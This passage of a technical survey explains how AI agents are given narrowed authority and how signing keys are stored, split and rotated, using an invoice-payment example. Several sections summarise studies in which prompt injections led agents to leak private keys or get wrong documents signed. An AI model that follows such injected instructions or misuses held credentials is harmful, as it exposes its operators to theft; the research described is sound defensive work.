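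Token exchange can record the original chain in the nested list, though the server may leave the list out. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival design, therefore overstates the problem when it criticises token exchange for keeping no record of the chain. Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force describe the problem more precisely. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that token exchange lacks interoperable rules for preserving and validating the path from one actor to the next, and defines six ways to do so.

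Exchanging a token for a new one does not use up the old one, and revoking a token does not necessarily revoke the tokens that came from it. An authorisation server also needs to authenticate the program that requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. A token can name in advance who may act for its subject, which gives the server grounds to refuse a sub-agent the token doesn't name.

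### Macaroons

Alternatively, holders can narrow a token themselves, without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and any holder can add more.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Only someone with the same key can calculate the code or check it, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The trick is to use each code as the key for the next one. Suppose the payment service makes a macaroon for the accounts agent with a root key K that only the service knows:

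- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most 2,000 euros per invoice")

The accounts agent receives the identifier, the text of the condition and s₁, but not s₀. To give the sub-agent a narrower macaroon, it adds a condition and calculates one more code:

- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "packaging supplier only")

The agent passes the identifier, both conditions and s₂ to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can add conditions with s₂ as the key, but it can't remove any. To remove the supplier condition, it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When the sub-agent makes a request, the payment service uses the identifier to look up K, recalculates the codes in order and compares the last one with the code in the macaroon. It then checks every condition against the request.

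A holder can also require evidence from a third party. The accounts agent might add a condition that the company's fraud-checking service must approve the payment. To do this, the agent makes a fresh key, encrypts the key and the condition for the fraud service, and also puts the key in the macaroon in a form that the payment service can recover. The sub-agent sends the encrypted part to the fraud service, which checks the payment and returns a second macaroon made with the fresh key. The payment service pays only if the sub-agent presents both macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues consider such conditions the main innovation of their design.

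A weakness of macaroons is that any service with the key K to check them can also issue them. Suppose the company's bookkeeping service also has to check macaroons before it records a payment. It needs K to repeat the calculation, but with K it can also calculate s₀ for any identifier and add any condition, such as "at most 200,000 euros per invoice", or none at all. The payment service would accept the result, since the codes are exactly the ones it would have calculated. A thief who breaks into the least protected service that holds K can therefore issue macaroons too.

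Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the root key lets its holder alter a macaroon and its conditions at will, so services cannot share the key widely, and only the service that made a macaroon can check it. They accepted this restriction because HMAC is orders of magnitude faster than public-key signatures. In the invoice example, the restriction means that the payment service issues the macaroon instead of the finance department, so the payment service needs some other evidence that the department agreed to it.

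### Signatures in place of the shared secret

Clever Cloud, a French hosting company, needed to pass authority between many small services that send requests to one another. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes the two options the company had. Services can check an ordinary signed token with only a public key, but every service that receives the token gets all the rights in it. Macaroons let a service narrow the token before passing it on, but every verifier needs the secret key. The company developed a token format called Biscuit so that services could narrow a token and still check it with a public key.

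A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. According to Biscuit's current documentation, the issuer signs the first block with its root key, and each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. In the invoice example, the finance system would create a new key pair, put the public key in the first block, and give the accounts agent the token and the secret key. The accounts agent would use that secret key to sign a second block containing the tighter limits and another new public key, then give the matching secret key to the sub-agent. Changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail.

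Any program with the finance system's public key can verify the whole token. The payment and bookkeeping services can both do so, but neither can write a grant, because a public key only verifies signatures. A thief who steals the bookkeeping service's copy of the key can't write one either. Only the issuer needs the secret key at the root.

The blocks contain rules in a version of Datalog, a simple logic language. The first block might list the rights that the issuer grants, and later blocks add checks, all of which must succeed. In Biscuit, a later block can't add rights, because the verifier applies its own policies in the context of the first block. If the accounts agent writes a new "right" into the second block, it has no effect. An example token in the documentation grants four rights over three files and takes up 249 bytes. Restricting it to reading one file increases its size to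 385 bytes.

Clever Cloud used the format for a remote administration program that receives its orders through a messaging system. Each copy gets a token that lets it listen only on its own channel, and each order comes with a short-lived token for sending the answer.

Biscuit is a token format, and it leaves open how a verifier finds the root key. Prakash builds the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on top of it. In AIP the blocks name the agents, and each agent signs its block with its own key, so the token shows who narrowed the grant and to whom it went. Prakash follows one example through the whole protocol:

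1. A person's system signs a first block that allows search and email, with a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and an expiry time 30 minutes away.
2. A coordinating agent adds a block for a research agent. It allows only search, reduces the budget to 100 cents and gives the reason, a query about climate policy.
3. The research agent calls a search tool and attaches the token. The tool's server downloads the root public key from the address in the first block, checks all the signatures and compares the limits.
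4. The research agent adds a last block with a digest of its result and a cost of 3 cents. It signs this block itself, so the cost is its own claim.

In step 3 the server uses the name in the token to find the key. As with a published key list, the server needs its own list of accepted issuers. Prakash requires each agent to sign its published identity file with its own key, and argues that this exposes a forged file even if an attacker has taken over the domain. But the file also contains the verification key, so an attacker who controls the domain can replace the key and sign the file again. The signature helps only a verifier that already has the key or can get it from another source.

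AIP's budgets also don't track total spending. Each one sets a ceiling for a single token, and Prakash leaves it to the surrounding software to add up what the agents spend. The protocol also assumes an honest verifier, and it does not by itself stop someone who copies a token from using it until it expires.

Prakash tested AIP with 600 attacks, 100 of each of six kinds, and it rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed delegations that went too deep and delegations without a stated reason, but only AIP has rules against these, so this difference was almost inevitable. In a task that two agents carried out with a live language model, creating, narrowing and checking AIP's tokens took only 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds.

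| Design | Who narrows the grant | What a verifier needs | Can a verifier create grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The issuer | The issuer's public key, if the issuer signs with a key pair | No |
| Macaroons | Any holder | The secret root key | Yes |
| Biscuit | Any holder | The issuer's public key | No |
| AIP | Any holder, under its own name | The issuer's public key, by way of a web address | No |

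### Tokens that work only for their holder

A chain of tokens shows which limits apply, but not necessarily who is presenting it. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, so if the sub-agent's token were a bearer token, a thief who copied it from a log file could spend up to its limits. A holder-bound token works only with proof that the presenter has a particular key or identity. The sub-grant in the invoice example is holder-bound because it contains the sub-agent's public key, and the payment service rejects any request not signed with the matching secret key.

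This requires the sub-agent to have a key, and the accounts agent to know that the key belongs to the right program. A company with thousands of short-lived programs cannot hand out keys manually. SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard for program identities, does it automatically. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) defines a trust domain as a set of programs under one authority, such as a company or one of its departments. Every program in the domain gets a name and a short-lived signed document that proves the name. Others check those documents with the domain's bundle, a collection of public keys that therefore serves as the trust anchor for the whole domain.

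SPIRE issues a document only after it has checked the machine and then the process. A central server keeps a register of names, with the conditions that a program must meet to receive each one. In Vega's example, a payments service must run on an Amazon machine in a certain security group, in the "payments" section of Kubernetes (software that distributes programs over many machines), under a certain service account, and from a certain program image. SPIRE then works as follows:

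1. On each machine, a local SPIRE program contacts the server and identifies the machine with a document from Amazon.
2. The server verifies the document, asks Amazon for further facts such as the security group, and returns the list of names that programs on this machine may have.
3. A process asks the local program for its identity. It needs no password for this.
4. The local program asks the operating system and Kubernetes about the process, and compares the answers with the conditions.
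5. If they match, the local program creates a key pair and sends the public key to the server, which signs a document for it. The process receives the document and the secret key.

The identity document expires after an hour by default, and the secret key never travels over the network. Only the server holds the keys that sign identity documents. An intruder who can write to the server's database can register their own programs or add their own keys to the bundle. An intruder who compromises an outside certification authority above the server compromises the entire trust domain. Vega recommends several small domains over one large one to contain the damage.

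The checks depend on what Amazon, Kubernetes and the operating system report. Hardware can supply stronger evidence about a machine. None of these checks covers what a language model is currently doing. After a prompt injection, the sub-agent is still the same process from the same image, so SPIRE keeps issuing it the same identity. If the accounts agent and the sub-agent run inside one process, a check on the process cannot tell them apart. Vega also states that SPIFFE and SPIRE cover only authentication. They can show that a request came from the company's payment sub-agent, but the grant must specify what the sub-agent may do.

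### Two organisations that accept each other's identities

If an outside firm runs the payment service and has its own trust domain, it needs the company's bundle to check the sub-agent's identity. SPIFFE's federation standard defines how the firm gets it. The company publishes the bundle at a web address, and an administrator at the payment firm enters three settings: the address, the method for authenticating the server there, and the name of the company's trust domain. The firm's systems then download the bundle regularly to learn about replaced keys, and distribute it to the programs that check identities.

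This relationship lets the payment firm verify the company's agents, but it does not let the company verify the payment service. For the sub-agent to confirm that it has reached the real payment service before it sends a request, the company has to set up a second relationship for the firm's bundle.

The administrator must enter all three settings explicitly, because software cannot safely infer one from another. In the standard's example, a web host lets its customer Alice publish files under the host's own address. She publishes her bundle there, and another customer, Bob, sets up federation with her. If Bob's software took the name of the trust domain from the web address, it would accept Alice's keys as the hosting company's, and she could pose as any of the company's programs. The administrator also needs a safe source for the settings, and the standard advises against relying on email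 because an attacker can forge or alter it.

For a similar reason, a verifier must never merge the bundles of different domains into one list. If it did, one client company's server could sign a document naming another client's accounts agent, and the signature would match a key on the list. One client could then act inside another's account, as in the Entra flaw.

Even with the right settings, the payment firm relies on several parties it does not control. It relies on the company's SPIRE server to give the sub-agent's name only to the sub-agent, and on the people who can edit the register. It also relies on the server that publishes the bundle, the platform that hosts that server, and the administrators of both. If the company keeps its bundle in Amazon's storage, Amazon could replace it with another. The company relies on the payment firm in the same ways for the bundle it downloads. One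 domain can also publish another's bundle, and a third can vouch for the domain that does so. The standard discourages long chains like this because a breach at any point compromises the next domain.

Federation gives the payment firm reliable names for the company's agents, but the firm still decides which grants, if any, each name may present.

### What agent frameworks provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether popular agent frameworks use the standards above, which were available to anyone building agents that year. They assume that an attacker controls everything the language model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what someone has delegated to it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents called LLM Shield, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps in these frameworks.

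They consider four attacks: an agent that uses legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose, a stolen token, an agent that obtains more permission than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent whose permission is too broad. From these attacks they derive eight requirements and rate each framework's default settings against them. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model and checked whether the tools executed calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 specification.

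| Requirement | MCP by default |
|---|---|
| Every grant traces back cryptographically to a person | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| A token works only for its holder | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Partly |
| Revocation reaches verifiers promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log ties each action to its chain | No |
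| Software outside the model decides on access | Partly |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the three claims to be an authorisation system and that all leave authorisation to developers, so the finding applies to the frameworks with nothing added. They report that an independent audit of an overlapping set of frameworks also found no check on each tool call by default. The ratings for MCP involve more judgement. A second table in the paper, on what each standard can provide, rates MCP differently on rotation, revocation and logging.

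To show that the existing techniques can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an authorisation broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. At each delegation, the broker makes a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent's identity. Only that agent can pass the token on. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its limits without consulting a model. As in token exchange, one party makes all the tokens, but the broker protects them with HMAC, as macaroons do, using a single secret that it keeps. This is safe as long as the broker is the only verifier.

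They compared the broker with a simple system they had built to model common practice, in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to do. All four attacks succeeded against that system, as its design implies, and the broker blocked all four. The result for the first attack is limited because the broker, like any check against limits, can stop a hijacked agent only when the attacker wants something outside those limits.

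The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a limit, widening one, or using a token whose parent the broker had revoked. It then rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens it was given. This is useful evidence that the program does not accept malformed tokens by mistake, but any correct program would be expected to do the same, because a random guess at a 128-bit code is right about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The test does not show whether the broker's key is secret, since someone who had copied the key could have made tokens that the broker accepted.

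Another test measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared bearer token, it could perform all 8,100. Under the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average, which was exactly the task delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that the size of the gap depends on how small the tasks are and how large the environment is. They put more weight on the fact that the broker's figure does not grow with the environment. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and making a new token took about 5.4.

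Dantuluri and Sundi did not use a live model in their evaluation, and they have not released the broker's code or built it into the frameworks they examined. The broker represents each action as a pair of a tool and a resource, which is simpler than how real tools work. A working system would have to translate each real payment request into the correct pair, or the check would be meaningless.

The broker failed the last test, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected. It accepted a request from an attacker who had a stolen token and could also present the victim's identity. The researchers list authenticated identities among their assumptions and describe the result as a boundary of the design. In the invoice example, binding a sub-grant to the sub-agent's key stops a thief who has only the sub-grant. But a thief who has also copied the key, or who can run code on the sub-agent's machine and request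 signatures there, can make any payment the sub-agent could.

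## Where signing keys are kept and who can use them

The exclusive-key assumption is that only the issuer can sign with the issuer's key. Whether it holds depends on key custody, meaning where the key is kept and who or what can use it. Custody can fail in two ways. An attacker may extract a copy of the key and use it to sign any message on any computer until the owner replaces the key. Alternatively, an attacker may leave the key in place and send a request that the program or device holding it will sign. This second attack requires continued access, and the request must pass any checks the holder makes before signing. In either case, a verifier cannot tell the resulting signature from an honest one.

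### Three kinds of key

In the invoice example, the finance department has a signing key for grants and the accounts agent has one for requests. The agent also borrows credentials for outside services, such as the company's mailbox password or an API key, which is a string that a program sends to a service to show whose account it is using.

The issuer's key is the most useful one to a thief, because they can sign grants for their own agent with it. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST prepared with CISA and the NSA, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) warn that a stolen token-signing key gives attackers "virtually unfettered access to connected systems".

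The agent's own key can be used only for what its grants permit. By Wednesday evening the accounts agent has made seven of its 20 payments. A thief who copies its key, and the grant usually stored beside it, can make at most 13 more payments of 2,000 euros, or 26,000 euros, and only to approved suppliers. The thief gains little without controlling one of those suppliers or the account number the company has for one. The copied key stops working on Saturday, but it will work again if the department issues next week's grant to the same key.

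A borrowed credential is often a bearer token that permits far more than the task requires, and the limits in Monday's grant do not restrict it. Agents that hold cryptocurrency have the same problem with their signing keys. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that whoever holds a private key on a blockchain directly controls the assets, and that nobody can reverse a completed transaction.

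### From a plain file to a separate program

Going down the table, fewer and fewer programs can read the key. The number that can get it used falls much more slowly.

| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can get it used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file or environment variable | Any program under the agent's account, and often the model | The same |
| Software vault | The vault's operator, and any program that fetches the key | Anyone who can log in to the vault or direct such a program |
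| Injection at run time | The running process, and anyone who can read its memory | Anyone who can direct that process |
| Separate local program | That program and the machine's administrator | The agent, within the program's rules |
| Hardware module or security chip | Nobody, short of an attack on the device | Any program with a valid session |
| Remote signing service | At most the service's operator | Anyone with permission to call the service |
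| Key split among several parties | Nobody alone | Enough parties acting together |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many frameworks guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that any tool the agent can call then has the same right to read the key as the agent itself. It cites the case of OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, from which instructions hidden in an email extracted private keys in under five minutes.

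Keys also leak without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, third-party packages that add abilities to an agent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back into the model's context. A line of code that prints a key for troubleshooting therefore puts the key in the model's context, and the model may repeat it. Of the leaked credentials, 89.6% were exploitable immediately.

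A software vault stores the key encrypted and gives it to programs that log in. This reduces the number of copies, but the tool's server holds the unencrypted key in memory during each call, and anyone who can dump that memory can get the key. The platform can instead inject the key into an isolated process at run time without writing it to disk. The key still enters ordinary memory, where a program with enough privileges can read it.

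A separate local program can keep the key away from the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a design for AI agents in healthcare, where an audit had found credentials scattered over start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. A small proxy runs beside each agent. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy, but only for listed destinations and within limits on the rate and size of requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial vault built on the same principle, in which agent code completed calls to outside services without holding a reusable credential. It attributes much of the remaining risk to what the agent may do through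 such calls.

If the separate program signs any message the agent submits, a hijacked agent can obtain any signature it wants, so it matters which kinds of request the program accepts. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) avoids this problem for SSH, the usual way of logging in to remote machines. Its broker runs the remote command itself instead of signing login challenges for the agent. It runs the command only if the command fits an approved template and the remote machine proves its identity with a key the broker already knows. For web services, the broker checks the destination and form of the request before adding the credential. A payment broker of this kind would accept a supplier and an amount, then write and sign the request itself.

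Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal their secrets. Agents with direct access to an API key disclosed it in every trial, while agents behind the broker never did. The tests are less informative about whether the broker prevents misuse, because no attempt to use a credential for an unapproved purpose succeeded against any system, including those without a broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

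The separate program also has to know which program is calling it. *Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) describes a design from the password-manager company 1Password in which a trusted application checks the calling program's code signature at every request. The application then issues a credential that lasts ten minutes or less, signed with a key in the computer's security chip. The agent never has a long-lived key, and a thief could use the token for a single call for only about a minute. Culea calls the complete design aspirational and concedes that another program under the same user account can still read tokens from memory while they are valid. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the key away from the agent, giving it only a handle it can use to request signatures. An operator can therefore move the key from a file to the operating system's keychain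 or to protected hardware without changing the agent.

These protections don't help if the agent can reach the key another way. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, states that its policy guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions directly. Jin and colleagues also exclude attackers with administrator rights from their threat model, since they could read the broker's memory or replace the broker.

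### Keys inside hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys, stores them and signs with them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that does similar work inside an ordinary computer. Programs usually use these devices through a standard interface called PKCS#11. A program opens a session, identifies a key by its handle, sends the data and receives a signature. If the device created the key, the key has never been in the computer's memory, so no memory dump or prompt injection can reveal it.

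Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft would require US federal agencies to keep token-signing keys in hardware for systems rated moderate-risk or above, and in an HSM for those rated high-risk. They rank HSMs above security chips, which have fewer protections and are often less isolated from the rest of the computer. They also accept confidential computing, in which the processor shields a program's memory from the operating system, but warn that it has a larger attack surface. They allow software isolation only for low-risk systems. Organisations often copy keys for backup or to share load among servers, and the draft would require backups to have protection equivalent to the original's.

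Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* argues that hardware security modules (HSMs) do little to control who can use a signing key. It adds that simple API keys now often control access to HSMs in the cloud. Anyone who gets such an API key from a configuration file could then sign while the signing key stays inside the device.

### A hardware key that an agent can call

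Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, studied what happens when an AI agent is the program that calls the hardware. Their agent signs documents and code changes through a keystore, which it reaches as an MCP tool. Any request in a valid session succeeds, whether it came from the operator or from text the agent read, so the attacker's task changes from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key". They put five layers between the request and the signature:

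1. Identity. The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, and an unregistered agent cannot open a session.
2. Session. Each conversation gets a short-lived token that contains the user's request word for word, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. The agent cannot change it.
3. Fixed rules. Ordinary code checks that the operator has allowed this tool, that signatures remain, and that the content matches any earlier commitment. It also flags a session in which the agent has fetched outside material.
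4. A model as filter. A second language model compares the planned signature with the user's request, and approves it, blocks it or refers it to a person.
5. Hardware. The device signs and returns only the signature.

How well the layers work depends on whether anyone knows the content in advance. Suppose an operator has reviewed an exact code change and wants the agent only to submit it. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator calculates a digest of the change, a short code that is different for any other text, and registers it through a function the agent cannot call. When the agent later requests a signature, the third layer calculates the digest of what it is about to sign and refuses if the two differ. The check takes less than a millisecond, and nothing the model has read can affect the result. Each session holds only one registered digest at a time, so an attacker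 cannot substitute another approved document.

If the operator instead asks the agent to find a bug and write the fix, there is no content to commit to yet. The software holds the request until a person confirms it, and refuses it if nobody answers. The model-based filter failed one of the study's probes, so the guarantee depends on the committed digest or a person's confirmation.

For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio used attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three user tasks with four attacker goals and ran each combination four times on three models, for 144 trials. Three of the goals were to get the wrong document signed, and the fourth was to read out a private key. Without the protections, 26 attacks succeeded (18.1%). With all five layers of protection and a digest committed in advance, none did. From 144 trials alone, a true rate of up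 to 2.6% is still plausible, but the digest comparison gives a stronger reason to expect zero for substituted documents.

A hardware keystore alone did not always stop an attacker from getting the wrong document signed. In the unprotected trials of that attack, the key was behind the keystore interface and only the other layers were off, and the attacker succeeded in 18 of 108. In the unprotected trials where the attacker wanted the key itself, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent gave it away in 8 of 36. When the key was in the keystore, the agent had no key file to read.

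The researchers told the models to follow every instruction they met, so the 18.1% does not estimate the danger to an ordinary agent. They also left out a fourth model, which resisted 47 of 48 attacks without any protection. In separate tests with no committed digest, attacks that put instructions in tool descriptions succeeded in 86.7% of unprotected trials with one model and in all of them with another. The rule requiring a person's confirmation reduced both figures to zero, but nobody answered the confirmation requests in those trials, so they don't show what a busy person would have approved. With the layers on, the models completed all ten legitimate tasks they attempted.

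A signature took about 10 milliseconds with a software emulator of a hardware module and about 350 milliseconds with a real TPM. The filter added roughly another second. When 20 agents shared the TPM, the average wait was 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, all because the session had expired or used up its quota. Sambrook and Sovio recommend the design for rare, valuable signatures. It would suit an invoice agent that makes 20 payments a week, but not a server that signs every request it sends.

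The study excludes a compromised operating system kernel, physical attacks on the device and attacks that measure its timing. The kernel exclusion matters most because the first four layers are ordinary software. An intruder who controls the operating system could bypass them and send requests directly to the device without learning the key. Operators can also bypass the layers by accident. The researchers show how to connect the keystore to Git, a common tool for managing code, but that connection skips all four layers. They therefore tell operators never to let people's tools and the agent share a key.

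Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same principle could apply to payments, with the operator committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The finance department could do this for its monthly rent. Nobody knew in advance that the packaging supplier's invoice would be for 1,450 euros, so that payment would need a person's confirmation or have to rely on the limits in the grant.

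### Remote signing services

A company can also keep its key in a remote service that signs on request, such as the key management services cloud providers sell. An intruder who breaks into the company's machines then cannot copy the key, but can still have messages signed if they obtain the right to call the service.

This happened to Resolv, a cryptocurrency project whose USR token is meant to be worth $1. Users deposited collateral, and a service run by Resolv verified the deposit and authorised the creation of new tokens. According to CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, on 22 March 2026 attackers who had broken into Resolv's cloud infrastructure gained access to Amazon's key management service there. They made real deposits of about $100,000 to $200,000, then authorised the creation of 80 million tokens in two transactions. The token's price fell from $1 to 3 cents, and losses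 were about $26.8 million.

Rekt's *Resolv Labs* (2026) traces the Resolv breach to another project where a contractor had worked. A stolen GitHub credential led to signing credentials and then, after days of reconnaissance, to the key in Resolv's cloud. That key alone was enough to create tokens, and the blockchain contract set no limit on the amount. A contract that compared the number of new tokens with the deposit would have rejected both transactions, whoever had signed them.

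The signing service can enforce limits of this kind too. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping hard constraints, such as spending caps, approved counterparties and time windows, as close as possible to an agent's wallet. It leaves questions that need interpretation, such as whether an allowed counterparty is also an appropriate one, to other software and to people. In the invoice example, a signing service could hold the accounts agent's key and refuse to sign any request above 2,000 euros. An attacker who took over the agent could then do only what the grant permits, and only until the company cut off the agent's access. The attacker must not be able to edit the service's policy, or they could raise the limits.

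### Splitting a key

Resolv's attackers needed only one key, but a company can split a key among several parties so that a minimum number of them, called the threshold, must cooperate to use it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 9 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The dealer draws a straight line that has the value 9 at position 0 and rises by 2 at each step. The parties receive its values at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 13 and 15. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its value at position 0, which is the secret. With only one point, a line can be drawn to any possible secret. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret.

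In a threshold signature scheme, the parties use their shares to produce a signature together without ever putting the key back together. If a thief compromises each share independently with probability 5%, the probability of compromising at least two of three is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

If a company splits a signing key into three shares, any two of which are enough to sign, and each share independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. The first term covers the three ways to compromise exactly two shares, and the second covers the compromise of all three. The result is 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% for a single key. The company can also lose one share and still sign. Requiring all three shares would reduce the risk of theft to 0.0125%, but if each share also had a 5% chance of being lost, the company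 would have a 14.3% chance of losing the use of its key.

The calculation assumes that the signers are compromised independently. If all three run the same program on the same cloud account, a flaw in the program or a stolen administrator password compromises all of them together. In the worst case, every compromise has such a shared cause, and the probability returns to 5%. Even if only one percentage point of each signer's 5% comes from a cause that affects all three, the probability that the group is compromised is about 1.5%, twice the original figure.

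The gain also disappears if all three signers sign whatever the accounts agent submits, because an attacker can then get every signature needed with one prompt injection, without compromising any share. The 0.725% is the risk that an attacker extracts the key, and it doesn't include the risk that an attacker gets the key used, which here equals the risk that someone deceives the agent. A quorum reduces that second risk only if its members check requests against information the agent does not supply, such as the department's own list of suppliers.

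Human signers are not automatically independent either. On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people's signatures. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written that day by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices and changed what the signers saw in the wallet's interface. The signers believed they were approving routine transactions, and their signatures were valid, so the attackers did not need to copy any keys.

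### Quorums of hardware modules

Splitting a key has been hard to combine with hardware security modules (HSMs), because each member of a threshold signature scheme computes a partial signature, which ordinary HSMs don't support. Standard hash-based signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are also hard to split efficiently, according to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026). Porechna, of the company EternaX Labs, proposes that members sign with ordinary keys in ordinary HSMs and get the threshold property from a separate number, called a seal.

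In the invoice example, suppose that any two of the finance director, the treasurer and a risk officer must approve Monday's grant. In advance, the three jointly create two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, that none of them knows, and each receives a share of both. The payment service stores a commitment to each share, which is a digest that fixes the share without revealing it. Approval then works like this:

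1. Each member's software calculates a number x from the text of the grant and an identifier for this pair of secrets.
2. Each approving member multiplies their share of k₁ by x and adds their share of k₂.
3. Each member's HSM signs the result, together with the two shares, using that member's ordinary key.
4. The payment service checks that at least two registered members have signed, that the shares match the stored commitments, and that each result follows from its shares.
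5. It combines the results into the seal, k₁x + k₂, accepts the grant, and marks this pair of secrets as used.

For example, let k₁ be 4, with shares 5 and 6 for the first two members, and let k₂ be the 9 from before, with shares 11 and 13. If x is 3, the members calculate 5 × 3 + 11 = 26 and 6 × 3 + 13 = 31. The straight line through these two results has the value 21 at position 0, which equals 4 × 3 + 9.

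With an ordinary quorum, a thief who has two members' signing keys can approve anything. Here the thief also needs their shares, which are separate from the keys and typically stored elsewhere. The members can also replace all the unused shares from time to time, which makes a single stolen share useless. However, members reveal their shares when they approve a grant. If two members approve a grant that the payment service never processes, a thief with both signing keys can reuse those shares for a different grant. Porechna therefore advises freezing the pair of secrets used for any such unprocessed grant as soon as someone discovers the theft.

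The hardware protects only the signing keys. Each member's signing software holds the shares, so a member who runs it on the computer that controls the HSM may lose both protections in one break-in. The members must also prepare a new pair of secrets for every approval, although Porechna calculates that 20 members preparing 10,000 approvals would each transmit only about 12 megabytes. Porechna intends the design for rare, high-value operations. In the invoice example, the members would jointly sign the weekly grant, and the accounts agent would still sign each payment request alone.

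The verifier must carry out steps 4 and 5, so a bank that can check only ordinary signatures could not use the seal. Porechna proposes placing the final signing key in one more HSM, which signs only after checking the members' signatures and the seal. The bank then receives an ordinary signature, but anyone who compromises that HSM can bypass the quorum. Bribing or coercing enough members also defeats the scheme, as it would any quorum, and Porechna writes that no cryptography can replace the assumption that the members are independent.

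## How signing keys expire, rotate and are revoked

Careful storage makes theft less likely, but a company still has to replace its signing keys because employees lose laptops, some thefts still succeed, and researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind signature methods. The current-key assumption is that the key the verifier accepts is still valid when the check runs. A signature cannot prove this, because one made with a withdrawn key still passes the check. The payment service can refuse such a signature only if it has received notice of the withdrawal from another source.

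### Expiry, revocation, rotation and replacement

| Change | What stops working | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a grant | One grant, at the time written in it | Only the verifier, which compares that time with its clock |
| Revocation of a grant | One grant, before that time | The issuer records the revocation, and the verifier has to look it up |
| Rotation of the issuer's key | The old key, and in the end every grant signed with it | The issuer publishes a new key and withdraws the old one, and verifiers fetch the changes |
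| Replacement of a trust anchor | Everything that depends on the old anchor | An administrator, or someone the administrator has authorised, changes the settings of each verifier |

If the finance department issues a grant on Monday that expires on Friday, the grant ends without another message from the department. If the department discovers on Wednesday that the agent is paying some invoices twice, it can revoke the grant, but the payment service keeps paying until the revocation reaches it. Revoking the signing key instead would also stop every legitimate grant signed with that key. If the key is stolen, the department has to revoke it and sign the legitimate grants again with a new key.

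NIST's key management guidance, SP 800-57, calls the period in which a key is authorised for use its cryptoperiod. It suggests a cryptoperiod of at most about one to three years for a signing key. The matching verification key can have a longer one, because people need to check signatures after the signer has stopped making them. Limiting how long a key can sign also limits the damage if someone steals it and nobody notices. Many systems now use much shorter periods, and SPIFFE's federation standard describes key validity of weeks or even days as commonplace.

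### Rotation without an interruption

Suppose the finance system publishes its verification keys as a list on the web, and the payment service fetches the list once a day. The finance system can then change keys without holding up a payment:

1. On Wednesday it creates a new key pair and adds the new verification key to the list, next to the old one. It goes on signing with the old key.
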